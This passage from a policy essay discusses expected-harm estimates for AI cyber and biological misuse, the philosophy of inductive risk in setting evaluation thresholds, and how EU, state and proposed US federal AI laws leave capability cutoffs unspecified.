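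They divided the $500 billion among the types of attack to make the parts add up to the total, so the large share from commodity attacks is an assumption rather than a finding. They draw a firm conclusion only about public access. The estimate for trusted access is below $1 billion under their central assumptions but could exceed that if cybercrime is near the top of the range.

A company estimating the expected harm from its own model would have to choose many inputs. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on risk give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Estimates of expected harm are therefore more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for deciding close cases.

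### Why the method gives no number for biology

Researchers can check a cyber estimate against reported crimes and simulated attacks. For biological weapons, experts can estimate each of the three terms in the formula, but they have no data to check those estimates against. Sophisticated attacks have been so rare in modern times that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has measured the success rate for a whole attack, and the number of casualties is hypothetical.

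Multiplying three very uncertain numbers can give a range too wide to be useful. Suppose, to use invented figures, that experts estimated between one attempt a century and one a year, a chance of success between 0.1% and 10%, and between 1,000 and 1 million deaths per successful attempt. Expected deaths would then be anywhere from 0.01 to 100,000 a year. Even if one of the three ranges were narrowed tenfold, the highest estimate would still be a million times the lowest.

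The model's structure is also disputed, because some steps may have alternative routes. Anterola and colleagues found no biology test that covers a whole attack, still leaves room for AI models to improve, and has been checked across companies, so they give no value for expected harm.

### Whether testers may weigh the errors

Somebody has to choose K, and it isn't obvious that testers should. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a scientific hypothesis "inductive risk". Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because evidence never fully proves a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.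 On this view, a tester who reports that a model is "not dangerous" has already chosen a K.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide. Reporting probabilities suits AI tests well, because the same result may inform decisions with different values of K, such as whether to sell a model and whether to publish its weights. Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of 28% has still accepted the claim that the probability is 28%.

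Heather Douglas pointed out in 2000 that judgment enters well before researchers report a result. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists had to classify ambiguous slides of rat liver, and they disagreed about how many tumors the same slides showed. AI testers face similar choices when they set a token budget or decide whether a half-finished attack counts. Reporting a probability doesn't undo those choices, but testers can show their effect by reporting results under several budgets and scoring rules.

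Manski takes Jeffrey's idea further in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. Scientists can report the range of outcomes that remain possible, without picking one theory among those that fit the evidence or giving each a probability. Decision-makers can then combine that range with society's values. In the running example, the tester would report that true ability lies between 36 and 56, and the regulator would choose K. Officials with very different values could accept the same report.

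This separates the two jobs better than a verdict of "safe" or "dangerous", but not completely. A tester who excludes a bias of 11 points has judged the evidence against it good enough, which is the kind of decision Rudner described. If the tester widens the range without saying so, for fear of missing a danger, and the regulator chooses a high K for the same reason, they count that fear twice. Testers should therefore say how they chose the range and leave K to someone with the authority to set it. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

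### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly left that decision to companies. The EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, but it sets no cutoff for scores on capability tests. It requires measures against systemic risks to be proportionate to the severity and probability of those risks. This resembles a limit on expected harm, but the Act doesn't say how much expected harm is acceptable.

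Of these texts, only the Act's voluntary Code of Practice is known to address measurement error directly. It includes a safety margin but does not specify the size. GovAI notes that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biology, which makes their results hard to compare. It recommends that they link each capability threshold to a named response and report uplift in a standard format.

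US states have also relied on companies' own policies. After the controversy over an earlier California bill, SB 1047, state lawmakers shifted their attention from liability to transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Both laws define catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

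These numbers set how bad an event must be, but not how likely it must be or what test score should trigger safeguards. According to Anterola and colleagues, California penalizes developers only for failing to follow their own frameworks. A company could therefore comply by choosing a lenient cutoff and following it.

The July 2026 text of the federal FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) uses a similar definition and covers any "foreseeable and material risk" of such harm. That excerpt doesn't give a probability at which a risk becomes material. Under the expected-loss rule with fixed losses, a company that ignores risks below 10% is acting as though K were 9, while one that ignores only risks below 0.1% is acting as though K were 999.

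In December 2026, Congress was considering three major bills, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

| Bill | Who tests the model | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
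| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Advanced models need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. The government could use emergency powers against models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Those powers would be available almost at once, but most other measures would start after 18 months.

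None of the bills sets a cutoff score, according to descriptions by their sponsors and by Hashim and colleagues. There is a reasonable case for leaving scores to a regulator. The Foundation for American Innovation praised the July version of the FRONTIER Act for keeping technical standards out of the statute, since they go out of date quickly. A score written into law in early 2025 would probably have been based on token budgets that are now far too small. But a law could specify how to handle uncertainty without setting a score, for instance by requiring safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above 9%, which corresponds to a K of 10.

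A regulator also needs the capacity to use its powers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed federal framework, points out that a testing requirement is effective only if the government's AI testing center, CAISI, has the staff and tools to keep up with every major release. The institute thinks that because there are only about five leading companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch.

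The Trump administration already has some control over releases. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finalized a framework for advanced models in August 2026 but didn't publish it, and argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Companies and the public can't debate a cutoff, or the K it implies, if they can't see the rules.

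A law affects what happens when the evidence is unclear, even if it doesn't name a cutoff. If a company needs approval before releasing a model, as under the MONITOR Act, an inconclusive test probably delays the release. The release probably goes ahead if the law instead lets the company release the model unless the government blocks it.
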